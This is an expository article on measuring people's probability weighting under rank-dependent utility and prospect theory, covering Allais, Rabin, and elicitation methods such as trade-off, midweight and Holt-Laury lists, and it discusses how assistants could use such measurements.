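# Measuring how people weight bad outcomes, and using the measurements in AI objectives

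## Risk weighting and how it differs from diminishing marginal value

Risk weighting is the tendency to give an outcome more or less weight than its probability, depending on whether it is one of the better or worse possible outcomes. Economists and psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly by asking people to choose between gambles for money. It now has a practical use because people hand decisions to AI systems. An assistant that books flights has to decide whether a cheap connection is worth a 5% chance of a night in the airport. Assistants that invest savings or help choose a medical treatment face the same kind of question with more at stake. A good answer depends on how heavily the person they are helping would weight the bad outcome.

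Decision theorists reduce such problems to lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with their known probabilities, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. In the standard theory, a utility function, written u, assigns each outcome a number for how much it is worth to the person. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. A person who follows the theory picks the lottery with the highest expected utility.

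Many people would rather have $50 for certain than toss a coin for $100 or nothing, although the two are worth the same on average. Expected utility theory can explain this only by supposing that the first $50 is worth more to the person than the second. Economists call this diminishing marginal value, and it makes the graph of u flatten as the amounts grow. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, describes two people who both take the sure $50. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of something than risk going home with nothing. Alice chooses as she does because of how much each outcome is worth to her, while Bob is responding to the lottery as a whole. An analyst who allows only for expected utility has to treat Bob as if he, like Alice, valued the second $50 less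 than the first.

### One answer, two explanations

Suppose a person finds a 50-50 chance of 100 or 0 exactly as good as a sure 40, which economists call her certainty equivalent for the lottery. Two accounts fit her answer. She may be maximising expected utility with a utility function such as u(x) = x^0.756, since 40^0.756 is half of 100^0.756. Or an extra unit of money may be worth the same to her however much she has, so that u is a straight line, and she gives the better outcome of an even gamble a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.5. A weighting function, w, expresses this by turning the probability of doing at least as well as some outcome into a weight between 0 and 1, and here w(0.5) = 0.4.

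More questions of the same form may not distinguish the two accounts. If w(p) is p to the power 1.32, they agree on every lottery that offers a single prize and nothing otherwise. For example, a 25% chance of 100 is worth 16 on either account. They differ when both outcomes are above zero. If she is offered a 50-50 chance of 200 or 100, the lottery is worth 140 with a straight-line u and w(0.5) = 0.4 (100 plus 0.4 times the extra 100), but about 148 with the curved u and no weighting. The methods for separating u from w described in the next section use such differences.

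The two accounts extrapolate very differently, even though the error here is only eight units. Curvature depends on the amounts involved and on what the person already owns, whereas weighting depends on the outcomes' probabilities and ranks. An assistant fitted with the wrong account could do well on the choices it learned from and badly on choices involving larger or smaller amounts.

### The rank-dependent formula

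Rank-dependent utility, or RDU, combines both ingredients. Put the outcomes in order from best to worst, x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ … ≥ xₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The function w never decreases, and it runs from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. The decision weight of outcome xᵢ is a difference between two values of w:

πᵢ = w(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁)

The sum inside the first bracket is the probability of doing at least as well as xᵢ, and the sum inside the second is the probability of doing strictly better. For the best outcome there is nothing better, so its weight is just w(p₁). The value of the lottery is then

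RDU = π₁u(x₁) + π₂u(x₂) + … + πₙu(xₙ)

If w(p) = p, every decision weight equals the probability and the formula is expected utility again.

Take a lottery with a 5% chance of 200, a 90% chance of 100 and a 5% chance of 0. Let u be a straight line and let w(p) = p². The best outcome has a weight of 0.05² = 0.0025. The chance of getting at least 100 is 0.95, so the middle outcome has a weight of 0.95² − 0.05² = 0.90. What remains for the worst outcome is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. The value comes to 0.0025 × 200 + 0.90 × 100 = 90.5, against an average payoff of 100. The worst outcome counts for almost twice its probability and the best for a twentieth of its own. (There is a handy way to picture this particular w: the person values the lottery as if someone were going to run it twice and pay out the worse result.)

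Early models applied w to each probability separately, which is simpler but can rank a plainly better lottery below a worse one. For example, if w(p) = p², this method values an even chance of 100 or 101 at 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 101 = 50.25, which is less than a sure 100, even though the lottery never yields less than 100. The rank-dependent formula values the same lottery at 100.25. Ranking the lottery below the sure 100 violates a principle that decision theorists call stochastic dominance. Wakker's *Transforming Probabilities Without Violating Stochastic Dominance* gives a visual argument for using the rank-dependent formula instead.

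### Pessimistic and inverse-S weighting

The curve p² is convex: it lies below the diagonal and steepens towards certainty. A convex w is pessimistic, because it gives the worst outcomes more weight than their probability at the expense of the best ones. Laboratory data more often point to another shape. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, had 25 graduate students choose between lotteries and lists of sure amounts, and fitted this curve to their choices over gains:

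w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The median value of γ was 0.61. At that value the curve starts above the diagonal, crosses it a little above one third and stays below it until certainty. It is steep at both ends and shallow in the middle, which is why it is called inverse-S. The best and worst outcomes both get more weight than their probability, and the outcomes in between get less.

| Outcome | Probability | Chance of at least this much | Weight, w(p) = p² | Weight, inverse-S (γ = 0.61) |
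|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.0975 | 0.21 |

With a straight-line u, the inverse-S value of the lottery is about 92.5, close to the pessimist's 90.5 only because two large departures nearly offset each other. Without the middle outcome, the two values are far apart. A 5% chance of 200 and otherwise nothing, which has an average payoff of 10, is worth 0.50 to the pessimist and about 26 under the inverse-S curve. The pessimist is also not always the more cautious of the two, since the inverse-S curve gives the rare bad outcome in the table twice as much weight as p² does.

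On an inverse-S curve, the weight of a small probability depends on the rank of the outcome it belongs to, so the economists Fehr-Duda and Epper (2012), in *Probability and Risk*, warn against reading the shape as "people overweight small probabilities". On the fitted curve, a 5% chance has a weight of 0.13 if it belongs to the best outcome, 0.21 if it belongs to the worst, and under 0.03 if it belongs to a middle outcome with a 50% chance of something better.

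The curvature of u alone cannot explain the certainty equivalents that Tversky and Kahneman measured. The students in their experiment gave a median of $14 for a 5% chance of $100, $36 for a 50% chance and $78 for a 95% chance, so they were risk-seeking for the first gamble and risk-averse for the other two. A utility function that first steepens and then flattens could match those three answers, but it could not also match another median from the same experiment, $9 for a 10% chance of $50. If the medians are one person's answers and u(0) = 0, then $14 has 5% of the utility of $100, $36 has half the utility of $100, and $9 has a tenth of the utility of $50. Since $50 is worth more than $36, it has more than half the utility of $100, and a tenth of its utility is more than 5% of the utility of $100. So $9 would have to be worth more than $14.

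Fehr-Duda and Epper report the same pattern in Swiss students and in a representative sample of German-speaking Swiss adults. On average, both groups were risk-seeking at small probabilities of the best payoff and risk-averse at medium and large ones. But individuals differ considerably in the studies they review, and the most common curves are inverse-S and convex. An assistant that applied the average curve to every user would therefore choose long shots too often for some of them.

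### The Allais paradox

The older and better-known argument against expected utility comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who published it in 1953. It consists of two choices. In one, the options are

- $1 million for certain, or
- an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

In the other, they are

- an 11% chance of $1 million and otherwise nothing, or
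- a 10% chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing.

Most people take the certain million in one case and try for the $5 million in the other. Giving up a certain million for a gamble with a 1% risk of nothing seems foolish, while the difference between an 11% and a 10% chance of winning is hardly noticeable.

No utility function fits both choices. Let u(0) = 0, and let u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of $1 million and $5 million. A preference for the certain million requires u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5), which simplifies to 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5). A preference for the 10% chance of $5 million requires 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1), which contradicts the first inequality. Allais's argument is hard to rebut because it needs no assumption about psychology or the shape of u.

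With rank-dependent weights the contradiction disappears. Both preferences are possible as long as

1 − w(0.99) > w(0.11) − w(0.10)

For someone to make the Allais choices, the last percentage point before certainty has to matter more to her than the step from 10% to 11%. With w(p) = p², the weights of these two steps are 0.0199 and 0.0021. With the inverse-S curve, they are about 0.088 and 0.009. Weighting alone does not guarantee the Allais choices, even though they are its standard example, because they also depend on the curvature of u. Someone with w(p) = p² makes both choices only if $5 million is worth between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much to her as $1 million. If it is worth five times as much, she gambles in both cases.

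The pattern also appears among professional money managers. Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 of them two problems with payoffs that depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. In the first, 68% preferred a sure $25,000 to a bet that could pay $25,000, $75,000 or nothing. The second was identical except that, for one range of index changes, both options paid nothing instead of $25,000. In this version, 77% preferred the bet that could pay $75,000. Expected utility theory rules out making both of these choices, but 53% of the managers did.

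Other theories besides rank-dependent weighting also allow these choices. Fehr-Duda and Epper discuss disappointment aversion, in which people dread losing a prize they almost had and take the certain million to avoid that. Allais's choices show that something besides u affects people's decisions, but they don't identify what it is.

### Rabin's theorem and loss aversion

The other classic argument concerns the size of the stakes. Suppose a woman would turn down a coin toss in which she would lose $10 or win $11, however rich or poor she was. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) that if diminishing marginal value explains this seemingly mild caution, she must also turn down a coin toss in which she would lose $100 or win any amount, even a billion dollars.

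If she rejects the bet, the next $11 has no more utility to her than the last $10. Each of the 11 dollars above her present wealth is therefore worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much as each of the 10 dollars below it. Because she would reject the bet at any wealth, the value of a further dollar falls by at least one-eleventh every time her wealth rises by $21. After 47 such steps, when she is about $1,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth at most about a hundredth of what it was at the start. Further gains soon add almost no utility, while larger losses take away utility at a rate that grows just as quickly.

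The theorem does not require a person to reject small bets at every level of wealth. Buchak quotes another of Rabin's cases, in which a person rejects a coin toss between losing $100 and gaining $105 whenever her lifetime wealth is below $350,000. The theorem implies that, starting from $340,000, she would refuse to risk $4,000 for an even chance of gaining $635,670. Real people do refuse small bets but would gladly take that one, so the curvature of u over wealth can hardly explain the refusals.

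Risk weighting could explain the refusal and, in theory, resolve the paradox. If u is a straight line, a person refuses to risk $10 to gain $11 on a coin toss whenever w(0.5) is below 10/21, or about 0.476. The fitted inverse-S curve has w(0.5) = 0.42, which is low enough for her to refuse. At that value she would still risk $100 on a coin toss for any gain above about $138, which is cautious but reasonable.

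A rival explanation, which Rabin himself favoured, is loss aversion. On this account, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, usually their situation when they make the choice, and losses count for more than gains of the same size. Tversky and Kahneman put the factor at about 2. To accept an even chance of losing $100, their median student wanted an even chance of winning $202. They also asked a question that rank-dependent weighting without a reference point handles badly. Students had to say how large x must be for an even chance of −$50 or x to match an even chance of −$20 or $50. The median answer was $112, so $62 more on the winning side made up for $30 more on the losing side. When Tversky and Kahneman added $70 to each of the three fixed amounts, so that no outcome was a loss, $29 made up for $30. In another pair of questions, with larger amounts, the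 rate of compensation fell less, from about 2 to 1.35. Adding the money changed the sign of some outcomes but left their ranks and probabilities the same.

In *Resolving Rabin's paradox*, Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2020) compared weighting and loss aversion as explanations for refusing a small bet. They offered 77 students in Rotterdam an even chance of winning €11 or losing €10, and 88% refused. For each student, they also measured the probability of winning at which the two outcomes would have equal weight under RDU, which averaged 0.63. When this probability replaced 0.5, a student who was cautious only because of weighting should have accepted the bet, but 74% still refused. When the researchers allowed weighting to differ between gains and losses, the probability that equalised the weights averaged 0.52, and 87% refused.

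Their last comparison kept the final amounts of money the same and changed only the description. When the choice was described as money already in hand followed by a bet that could lose €10, 78% of participants declined the risk. When it was described as a choice between a sure €10 and a chance of €21 or nothing, 62% declined. Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that loss aversion explains Rabin's paradox and that weighting contributes nothing to it, though they stress that weighting matters in many other choices. The experiment was small and had small stakes, and since 62% stayed cautious even when the description included no loss, loss aversion doesn't explain all risk aversion. Still, refusals of small mixed bets are poor evidence about w, because an assistant that inferred a pessimistic weighting from them would probably be mistaking the effect of the reference point for weighting.

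*Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that arguments like Rabin's also apply to a broad range of alternatives to expected utility. Bleichrodt and colleagues reply, as Wakker had before them, that for RDU this depends on an implausible assumption about how people combine a new bet with the risks they already bear.

### One formula, three theories

John Quiggin's *A theory of anticipated utility* (1982) introduced the rank-dependent formula for lotteries with known probabilities, and Quiggin and Wakker's *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility* (1994) clarified its mathematical foundations. Menahem Yaari's "dual theory" (1987) keeps u linear and represents attitudes to risk entirely through w. David Schmeidler (1989) developed a version for events with unknown probabilities. Economists now call these theories and their later refinements RDU.

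Cumulative prospect theory (CPT), which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, adds a reference point to RDU. It splits a lottery into gains and losses relative to that point and gives each part its own weighting function. It also multiplies the value of losses by a loss-aversion factor, which had a median of 2.25 in their data. The weights build up from the best outcome downwards for gains, as in RDU, and from the worst outcome upwards for losses. CPT describes how people choose, and Tversky and Kahneman did not claim that people ought to choose that way.

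*Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2017) summarises a theory that does make a claim of this kind, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), which Buchak set out at length in a 2013 book. In REU, the weighting function is called the risk function. The formula starts with the worst outcome, which is the least anyone who takes the lottery can get, and adds each further improvement multiplied by the weighted probability of getting that improvement or more. For the lottery in the table, with w(p) = p², this gives 0 + 0.9025 × 100 + 0.0025 × 100, which is 90.5 again because the formula is the RDU formula with its terms in another order.

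Buchak's own example is a choice between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a start-up with a 20% chance of utility 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. For someone who maximizes expected utility, the start-up is worth 4.01, slightly more than the stable job. For someone with w(p) = p² it is worth only 3.10, and for someone who uses the square root of p it is worth 4.88. Buchak holds that all three people may be rational, which a later section examines. In REU the weighting is part of how a person pursues her goals, on a par with her utilities and her beliefs. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) extends the theory.

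For lotteries in which every outcome is a gain, the three theories assign the same value, given the same u and w. A curve that a psychologist measured to describe behaviour can therefore be used directly in Buchak's formula. The theories no longer agree when a lottery includes losses. RDU has a single w for all outcomes, so a person who gives the better outcome of an even gamble less than half the weight must do so whether the gamble is over gains or over losses. CPT allows her to give it less than half the weight for gains and more than half for losses. By Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, all 25 of their students had this mixed pattern, which RDU rules out.

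## Measuring the weighting with linked indifference questions

Either a curved u or a nonlinear w can explain a single certainty equivalent, so experimenters who want to measure w need questions in which one of the two cancels out. The methods in this section ask people what change would make two lotteries equally good, and most of them use each answer in the next question. Economists call these methods parameter-free because they measure u and w point by point, without assuming a formula for either.

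### The trade-off method

Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, introduced the trade-off method, which measures u. The experimenter fixes a probability p, two small "gauge" amounts, R and r, with R the larger, and a starting amount x₀ above both. The participant then compares

- a chance p of x₀, otherwise R, and
- a chance p of x₁, otherwise r.

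She states the x₁ that makes the two lotteries equally good. The second lottery pays less if she is unlucky, so x₁ must exceed x₀ by enough to compensate. The experimenter then replaces x₀ with x₁, keeping R and r the same, and she states the x₂ that compensates for the same shortfall. The experimenter repeats this as many times as needed.

Under RDU, her first answer means that

w(p)u(x₁) + (1 − w(p))u(r) = w(p)u(x₀) + (1 − w(p))u(R)

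which rearranges to

u(x₁) − u(x₀) = [u(R) − u(r)] × (1 − w(p)) / w(p)

Her second answer gives the same equation with u(x₂) − u(x₁) on the left. The right-hand side is unchanged, so the two steps are equal in utility, whatever w(p) is. A pessimist will ask for bigger steps than someone who weights outcomes by their probabilities, but her steps will also be equal in utility. The only condition is that p always belongs to the better outcome (or always to the worse one), because its decision weight depends on rank, so the gauge amounts must lie outside the range of the x's.

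The experimenter does not need to know p, as long as it stays the same. Wakker and Deneffe showed this with 54 students and junior doctors. Participants imagined that they had one of two diseases, with only a vague idea of which was more likely, and had to choose between two operations. Starting from 6 years of life, the amounts equally spaced in utility averaged 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years for the 41 people with usable answers. The gaps between these amounts generally widen, so people valued an extra year less the more years they already had.

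Twenty of the participants also considered a gamble between living x₄ years and living 6 years. They stated what chance of x₄ would make the gamble as good as living x₁, x₂ or x₃ years for certain. Expected utility predicts 25%, 50% and 75%. The average answers were 54%, 70% and 88%, and in a parallel experiment about investments they were 36%, 56% and 79%. Wakker and Deneffe treated these answers as a violation of expected utility, but under RDU they also give three points on w.

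### From utilities to weights

*Parameter-Free Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions* (Abdellaoui, 2000) combined the two kinds of question into a method for measuring w. The trade-off questions first produce the amounts x₀ to xₙ. Setting u(x₀) = 0 and u(xₙ) = 1 makes u(xᵢ) = i/n. The participant then finds the probability p at which receiving xᵢ for certain is exactly as good as a lottery that pays xₙ with probability p and x₀ otherwise. The lottery is worth w(p) × 1 + (1 − w(p)) × 0 = w(p) and the certain xᵢ is worth i/n, so w(p) = i/n.

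Suppose an invented participant, Clara, answers questions with gauge amounts of 50 and 0, a starting amount of 100, and p = 2/3. She finds a 2/3 chance of 100, otherwise 50, as good as a 2/3 chance of 145, otherwise nothing. When 145 replaces 100 in the first gamble, she needs 195 in the second to find them equally good. Repeating this step gives 250 and then 310. Her answers to the second set of questions complete the table.

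| Sure amount | Utility | Equally good chance of 310 (otherwise 100) | Point on w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | w(0) = 0 |
| 145 | 0.25 | 0.20 | w(0.20) = 0.25 |
| 195 | 0.50 | 0.58 | w(0.58) = 0.50 |
| 250 | 0.75 | 0.87 | w(0.87) = 0.75 |
| 310 | 1 | 1 | w(1) = 1 |

Clara's w is inverse-S. A 20% chance of the best outcome has a weight of 0.25, and so does a 13% chance of the worst. The table also shows how much of her caution comes from each source. The lottery with a 58% chance of 310 pays about 222 on average, yet she finds it only as good as 195. If she had the same u but weighted outcomes by their probabilities, she would value it at about 213 (interpolating linearly between the measured points of u). So diminishing marginal value accounts for about 9 units of the 27-unit gap, and weighting for the other 18.

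One drawback of Abdellaoui's procedure is that people answer in money at the first stage and in probabilities at the second. People tend to pay more attention to whatever they are asked to adjust, and Wakker and Deneffe suspected that this had raised the probabilities in their own data. Abdellaoui had people choose between pairs of options and worked out the point of indifference from their choices, rather than asking for a probability outright.

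In a medical study also published in 2000, Bleichrodt and Pinto kept the answers in years of life throughout. After six trade-off steps, participants stated the number of years z that made a gamble giving x₄ years with probability p and x₃ otherwise as good as one giving x₅ with probability p and z otherwise. Under RDU this gives w(p) = (1/2 − u(z)) / (2/3 − u(z)). The drawback is that z usually falls between two measured amounts, so its utility has to be interpolated.

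### The midweight method

Measuring u took four of Clara's seven answers. *The Midweight Method to Measure Attitudes Toward Risk and Ambiguity* (van de Kuilen and Wakker, 2011) needs only two trade-off questions for this part, to find an amount x₁ whose utility is halfway between those of x₀ and x₂. Every later question uses only these three amounts.

Clara's three outcomes are 100, 145 and 195, with utilities that can be set to 0, 0.5 and 1. If she finds a sure 145 as good as a 58% chance of 195, otherwise 100, then w(0.58) = 0.5. The experimenter next offers her a 58% chance of 145, otherwise 100, which is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. She finds it as good as a 20% chance of 195, otherwise 100, so w(0.20) = 0.25. The experimenter then offers her a 58% chance of 195, otherwise 145, which is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. She finds it as good as an 87% chance of 195, otherwise 100, so w(0.87)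 = 0.75.

The same reasoning gives the midpoint of w between any two probabilities. Take a lottery with probability a of x₂, probability d of x₁, and otherwise x₀. Now remove the middle outcome by moving part of its probability, g, up to x₂ and the rest down to x₀, and choose g so that the person is indifferent to the change. Because the steps from x₀ to x₁ and from x₁ to x₂ are equal in utility, the decision weight that moved up must equal the decision weight that moved down:

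w(a + g) − w(a) = w(a + d) − w(a + g)

So w(a + g) lies halfway between w(a) and w(a + d). This method gives n − 2 points on w from n indifferences, while Abdellaoui's gives (n − 1)/2. Measuring five points therefore takes seven indifferences instead of eleven.

Each indifference still takes several choices, because the experimenter finds it by bisection. For instance, in the search for the probability with weight one half, six participants preferred the sure amount to a 50% chance of x₂. They then chose x₂ over the sure amount when its chance was 75% and again at 63%, but turned it down at 57% and 60%. Their point of indifference was therefore between 60% and 63%, and the experimenter recorded the midpoint, 61.5%.

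### Drawing the preferred distribution

Donkers, Lourenço and colleagues (2013), in *Using Preferred Outcome Distributions to Estimate Value and Probability Weighting Functions*, used a method without linked questions. Their participants saw 100 markers on a screen, each representing a 1% chance, and dragged them onto amounts between €0 and €2,000. A budget meter kept them from putting every marker on €2,000. They had to accept worse outcomes for some markers to get better ones for others, and could get a higher average by taking more risk.

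Behind the meter is a set of prices from financial theory, in which a euro paid when markets do badly costs more than a euro paid when they do well. The program always assigns the most expensive states of the market to the lowest amounts, since that is the cheapest way to obtain any given distribution. A participant who has found her favourite distribution cannot gain by shifting money between markers. For each marker, then,

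decision weight × marginal utility of its amount = λ × price

where λ is the same for all her markers. One distribution cannot separate the weight from the marginal utility. Donkers and colleagues therefore had people draw a second one under different prices. The marker with a given rank has the same decision weight in both drawings, so dividing one equation by the other removes the weight and leaves a ratio of marginal utilities. Once the experimenter has u from these ratios, the weights follow, because they must add up to 1.

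The cancellation works as in the trade-off method, but no question depends on an earlier answer. The task took about 20 minutes, nearly half of it spent on an instruction video and test questions. The calculation assumes that participants found exactly the distribution they liked best, but they could place markers only at €100 intervals.

### What the experiments found

Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt (2007), in *Eliciting Gul's theory of disappointment aversion by the tradeoff method*, reanalysed both studies from 2000. Abdellaoui had tested 40 economics students in France, using six trade-off steps that started at 1,000 francs (about €150). For gains, one student drawn by lot received a real payment. Bleichrodt and Pinto had tested 51 economics students in Spain with hypothetical treatments. They dropped one student who refused to make any trade-offs and another whose answers went beyond the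 gauge amounts, which changed the ranking.

| Study | Participants analysed | Outcomes | Typical w | Differences between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdellaoui | 40 | Money (gains) | Inverse-S | At w = 1/6, 38% gave the chance less weight than its probability; at w = 5/6, 98% did |
| Bleichrodt and Pinto | 49 | Years of life | Inverse-S | 4% gave a 10% chance less weight than its probability; 91% did so for a 90% chance |
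| van de Kuilen and Wakker | 64 | Money | Convex | 53% convex, 23% concave, 10% inverse-S, 12% unclassified |
| Donkers and colleagues | 134 | Money | Convex | 77% convex, 6% concave, 14% inverse-S (categories overlap) |

Utility for money was close to linear. In Abdellaoui's data, the median exponent of a power function was 0.89 for gains, where 1 is linear, and in the midweight experiment the median steps were nearly equal, at €32.25 and €30.75. For years of life, the exponent was 0.77. Over amounts like these, most of the typical person's caution about money comes from w.

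The typical w is harder to determine. In the midweight experiment, the median participant gave a weight of one-eighth to a 29% chance of the best outcome and a weight of one half to a 62% chance. These weights are pessimistic along the whole curve, whereas most people in the two studies from 2000 overweighted small chances of the best outcome. Results conflict even among studies that measured outcomes in years of life. About a quarter of Bleichrodt and Pinto's participants underweighted a 25% chance, but Wakker and Deneffe's participants needed a 54% chance, on average, to reach a weight of 0.25.

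van de Kuilen and Wakker count some 50 studies in which most people had inverse-S curves, and offer explanations for their own exception. Their questions hold the amounts fixed and vary the probabilities, which may make people more sensitive to differences in probability than they usually are. Random error may also have produced some of the inverse-S curves in other studies. If someone's true weight for a 10% chance is 0.1, a careless answer can be too low by 0.1 at most but too high by as much as 0.9, so the average comes out too high. With midpoints there is as much room for error on one side as on the other. By their own account these explanations came after the fact, and they describe weighting as more "volatile" than utility and dependent on how one measures it.

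Donkers and colleagues found an average curve closer to the diagonal than the midweight curve is, and counted this in their tool's favour. But the two curves come from different groups of students, and those using the markers had also done four practice rounds in which they watched outcomes being drawn at random. The practice may have changed the weighting that the tool was meant to measure.

People differ widely in all of these experiments. In the midweight data, the measured probabilities had standard deviations of about 0.2. The typical participant needed a 62% chance to reach a weight of one half, but needing only 42%, or as much as 82%, was not unusual. Twenty of the 64 participants needed less than 50%, which makes them optimists at that point on the curve. The median curve would be a poor guide to what any one participant wanted.

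A better test of a measured curve is whether it predicts the same person's other choices. Van de Kuilen and Wakker tried this in a second experiment with 41 students. The payoffs depended on the temperature in Eindhoven eleven days later, so the students had to judge the probabilities themselves. The typical curve in this experiment was inverse-S. Two practice questions had the structure of Allais's choices, and the students' measured curves, together with a fitted power function for u, correctly predicted both choices for 23 of the 41. Random guessing would have been right for about 10, and predicting the most common pair of choices for everyone would have been right for 18, so the individual measurements improved only modestly on a prediction based on the group.

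### How errors travel along the chain

An error in one answer carries over into every later question in the chain. Wakker and Deneffe point out that if errors are independent and equally large, the ninth amount in a trade-off sequence will have three times the error of the first.

To find out how much this matters, van de Kuilen and Wakker simulated a respondent with a known u and w. They added random errors with a standard deviation of 5% to the utility steps and the probabilities, and ran the procedure 1,000 times. The standard deviation of each measured probability stayed below 0.05. Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt also report that error propagation caused no problems in the two studies from 2000. These results are reassuring if real respondents' errors are as small as the simulated ones.

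They are less reassuring for describing one person. Suppose Clara answered the trade-off questions carelessly, and 145 really has a utility of 0.55 on the scale from 100 to 195, instead of 0.50. The true weights of the three probabilities she gave are then about 0.55, 0.30 and 0.80, but the experimenter records 0.50, 0.25 and 0.75. One bad answer about money makes her look more pessimistic along the entire curve. Across a large group these mistakes tend to cancel out, but an assistant working for Clara would have only her answers.

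In the midweight experiment, participants gave x₁ and x₂ twice, and the experimenters used the averages. The two rounds did not differ significantly, which is evidence against a general drift, but individual mistakes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Participants gave each probability only once, so there is no way to tell how much of the 0.2 spread between participants was error.

Participants who take a shortcut can cause a similar error. In Wakker and Deneffe's experiments, 16 of 81 participants added the same amount at every trade-off step. Some of them may have had a linear u, but for anyone who was only saving effort, the method would still record a linear u and attribute all of their caution to w.

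Wakker and Deneffe proposed checking for such problems by repeating part of the chain with other gauge amounts. Clara might say, for example, that a 2/3 chance of 145, otherwise 10, is as good as a 2/3 chance of 100, otherwise 58. She should also find a 2/3 chance of 195, otherwise 10, as good as a 2/3 chance of 145, otherwise 58. Wakker and Deneffe designed the method for advising clients, where the adviser would point out an inconsistency and ask the client to resolve it.

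### Gaining by misreporting

Experimenters usually pay participants according to one of their choices, picked at random. In a chained design, this rewards exaggeration. If Clara claimed she needed 500 instead of 145 to make up for the shortfall, the next question would offer her a chance of 500, and the later questions would be more valuable too. Donkers and colleagues avoid chains partly for this reason.

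van de Kuilen and Wakker reply that participants would find the trick hard to discover. They made only choices, and the amounts that reappeared in later questions were midpoints that they had never seen. When asked afterwards how they had decided, none of the 64 mentioned the link between questions. That is good evidence for students who spent 20 minutes on an unfamiliar task, and weaker evidence for people who know how the method works. The incentive comes from the payment, however. Someone answering hypothetical questions so that an assistant can act as she would wish has little reason to exaggerate.

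### When the range of outcomes changes

The trade-off method assumes that w(p) stays the same as the amounts grow. *Range-Fixed Trade-Off Method* (2026) challenges this assumption, citing earlier experiments in which people gave the better outcome less weight when the stakes were higher. If w(p) falls along the chain, then (1 − w(p)) / w(p) rises, and each step covers more utility than the one before. An experimenter who treats the steps as equal in utility will find too much curvature in u, and the error will carry over into the estimate of w.

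Their remedy is to add a third outcome, so that every question spans the same range. In their experiment, participants compared

- a 10% chance of 6,000 yuan, a 50% chance of 200 and a 40% chance of nothing, and
- a 10% chance of 5,000 yuan, a 50% chance of x₁ and a 40% chance of nothing.

As before, x₁ then replaces the 200, and so on. The outcomes in each choice range from 0 to 6,000, so the decision weights stay the same even if w depends on the range, and they cancel as they do in the original method.

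The researchers had 55 people complete both versions a week apart, in random order. The average exponent of u was 0.83 with the range fixed and 0.64 with the original method. As the researchers had predicted, most people (47 of the 55) had a higher exponent with the range fixed. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because participants reversed only 7% of the choices they faced a second time. Both versions gave an inverse-S w, which crossed the diagonal at about 0.33 with the range fixed and at about 0.50 with the original method.

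*Range-Fixed Trade-Off Method* presents this as evidence that the new version is more accurate, partly because earlier studies also put the crossing near one third. But besides the difference in range, the new version has three outcomes per lottery instead of two and includes 5,000 and 6,000 yuan in every question. Either difference could have affected the answers, and nobody knows the participants' true u. The experiment does show that two methods that should agree under RDU gave the same people noticeably different curves.

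If the range does affect w, holding the range constant removes the bias from u, but a person still has no single w, because w changes with the range. The midweight method has the same limitation. Its questions about w all use the same three amounts, so the points on the curve are comparable, but a curve measured between €60 and €123 may not describe how the same person would weight losing her savings. An assistant would have to measure w again with amounts close to those in the decision it was making.

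## Estimating the weighting statistically from many choices

Most published estimates of w come from statistical fits, not from chains of linked questions. The experimenter prepares a fixed set of questions, assumes formulas for u, w and random error, and finds the parameter values that make the participants' answers most probable. The questions may ask for choices between two lotteries, certainty equivalents, or responses to price lists, which are tables of choices in which one option improves from row to row. Because the questions are fixed in advance, a careless answer is one bad observation among many and does not distort later questions. But the result depends on the formulas and on whether the questions provide enough information to distinguish u from w.

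### The Holt-Laury list

The best-known price list is one that the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury introduced in 2002. In each of its ten rows, the participant chooses between

- option A, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and
- option B, which pays $3.85 or $0.10.

In each row, both options have the same chance of paying their higher amount. That chance is 10% in the first row and rises by ten percentage points a row, reaching 100% in the tenth. Someone who cares only about the average payoff picks A in the first four rows and B after that. In the fifth row, B pays $1.975 on average and A pays $1.80.

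Many people switch later, and researchers usually use the switching row to measure how curved u is. They assume expected utility and the formula u(x) = x^(1−r)/(1−r), where r = 0 makes u a straight line and a higher r makes it more curved. Under these assumptions, a person who first picks B in row six has an r between 0.14 and 0.41.

Drichoutis and Lusk (2012), in *What can multiple price lists really tell us about risk preferences?*, argue that the list is better suited to measuring w. Under RDU, a person picks A as long as

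w(p) / (1 − w(p)) < [u(1.60) − u(0.10)] / [u(3.85) − u(2.00)]

Only the left-hand side changes from row to row, because every row uses the same four amounts of money. If u is a straight line, the right-hand side is 1.50/1.85, and the person switches in the first row where w(p) exceeds 0.448. On Tversky and Kahneman's curve with γ = 0.6, w(0.5) is 0.416 and w(0.6) is 0.467. She therefore switches in row six, and an analyst who ignores weighting concludes that her u is curved.

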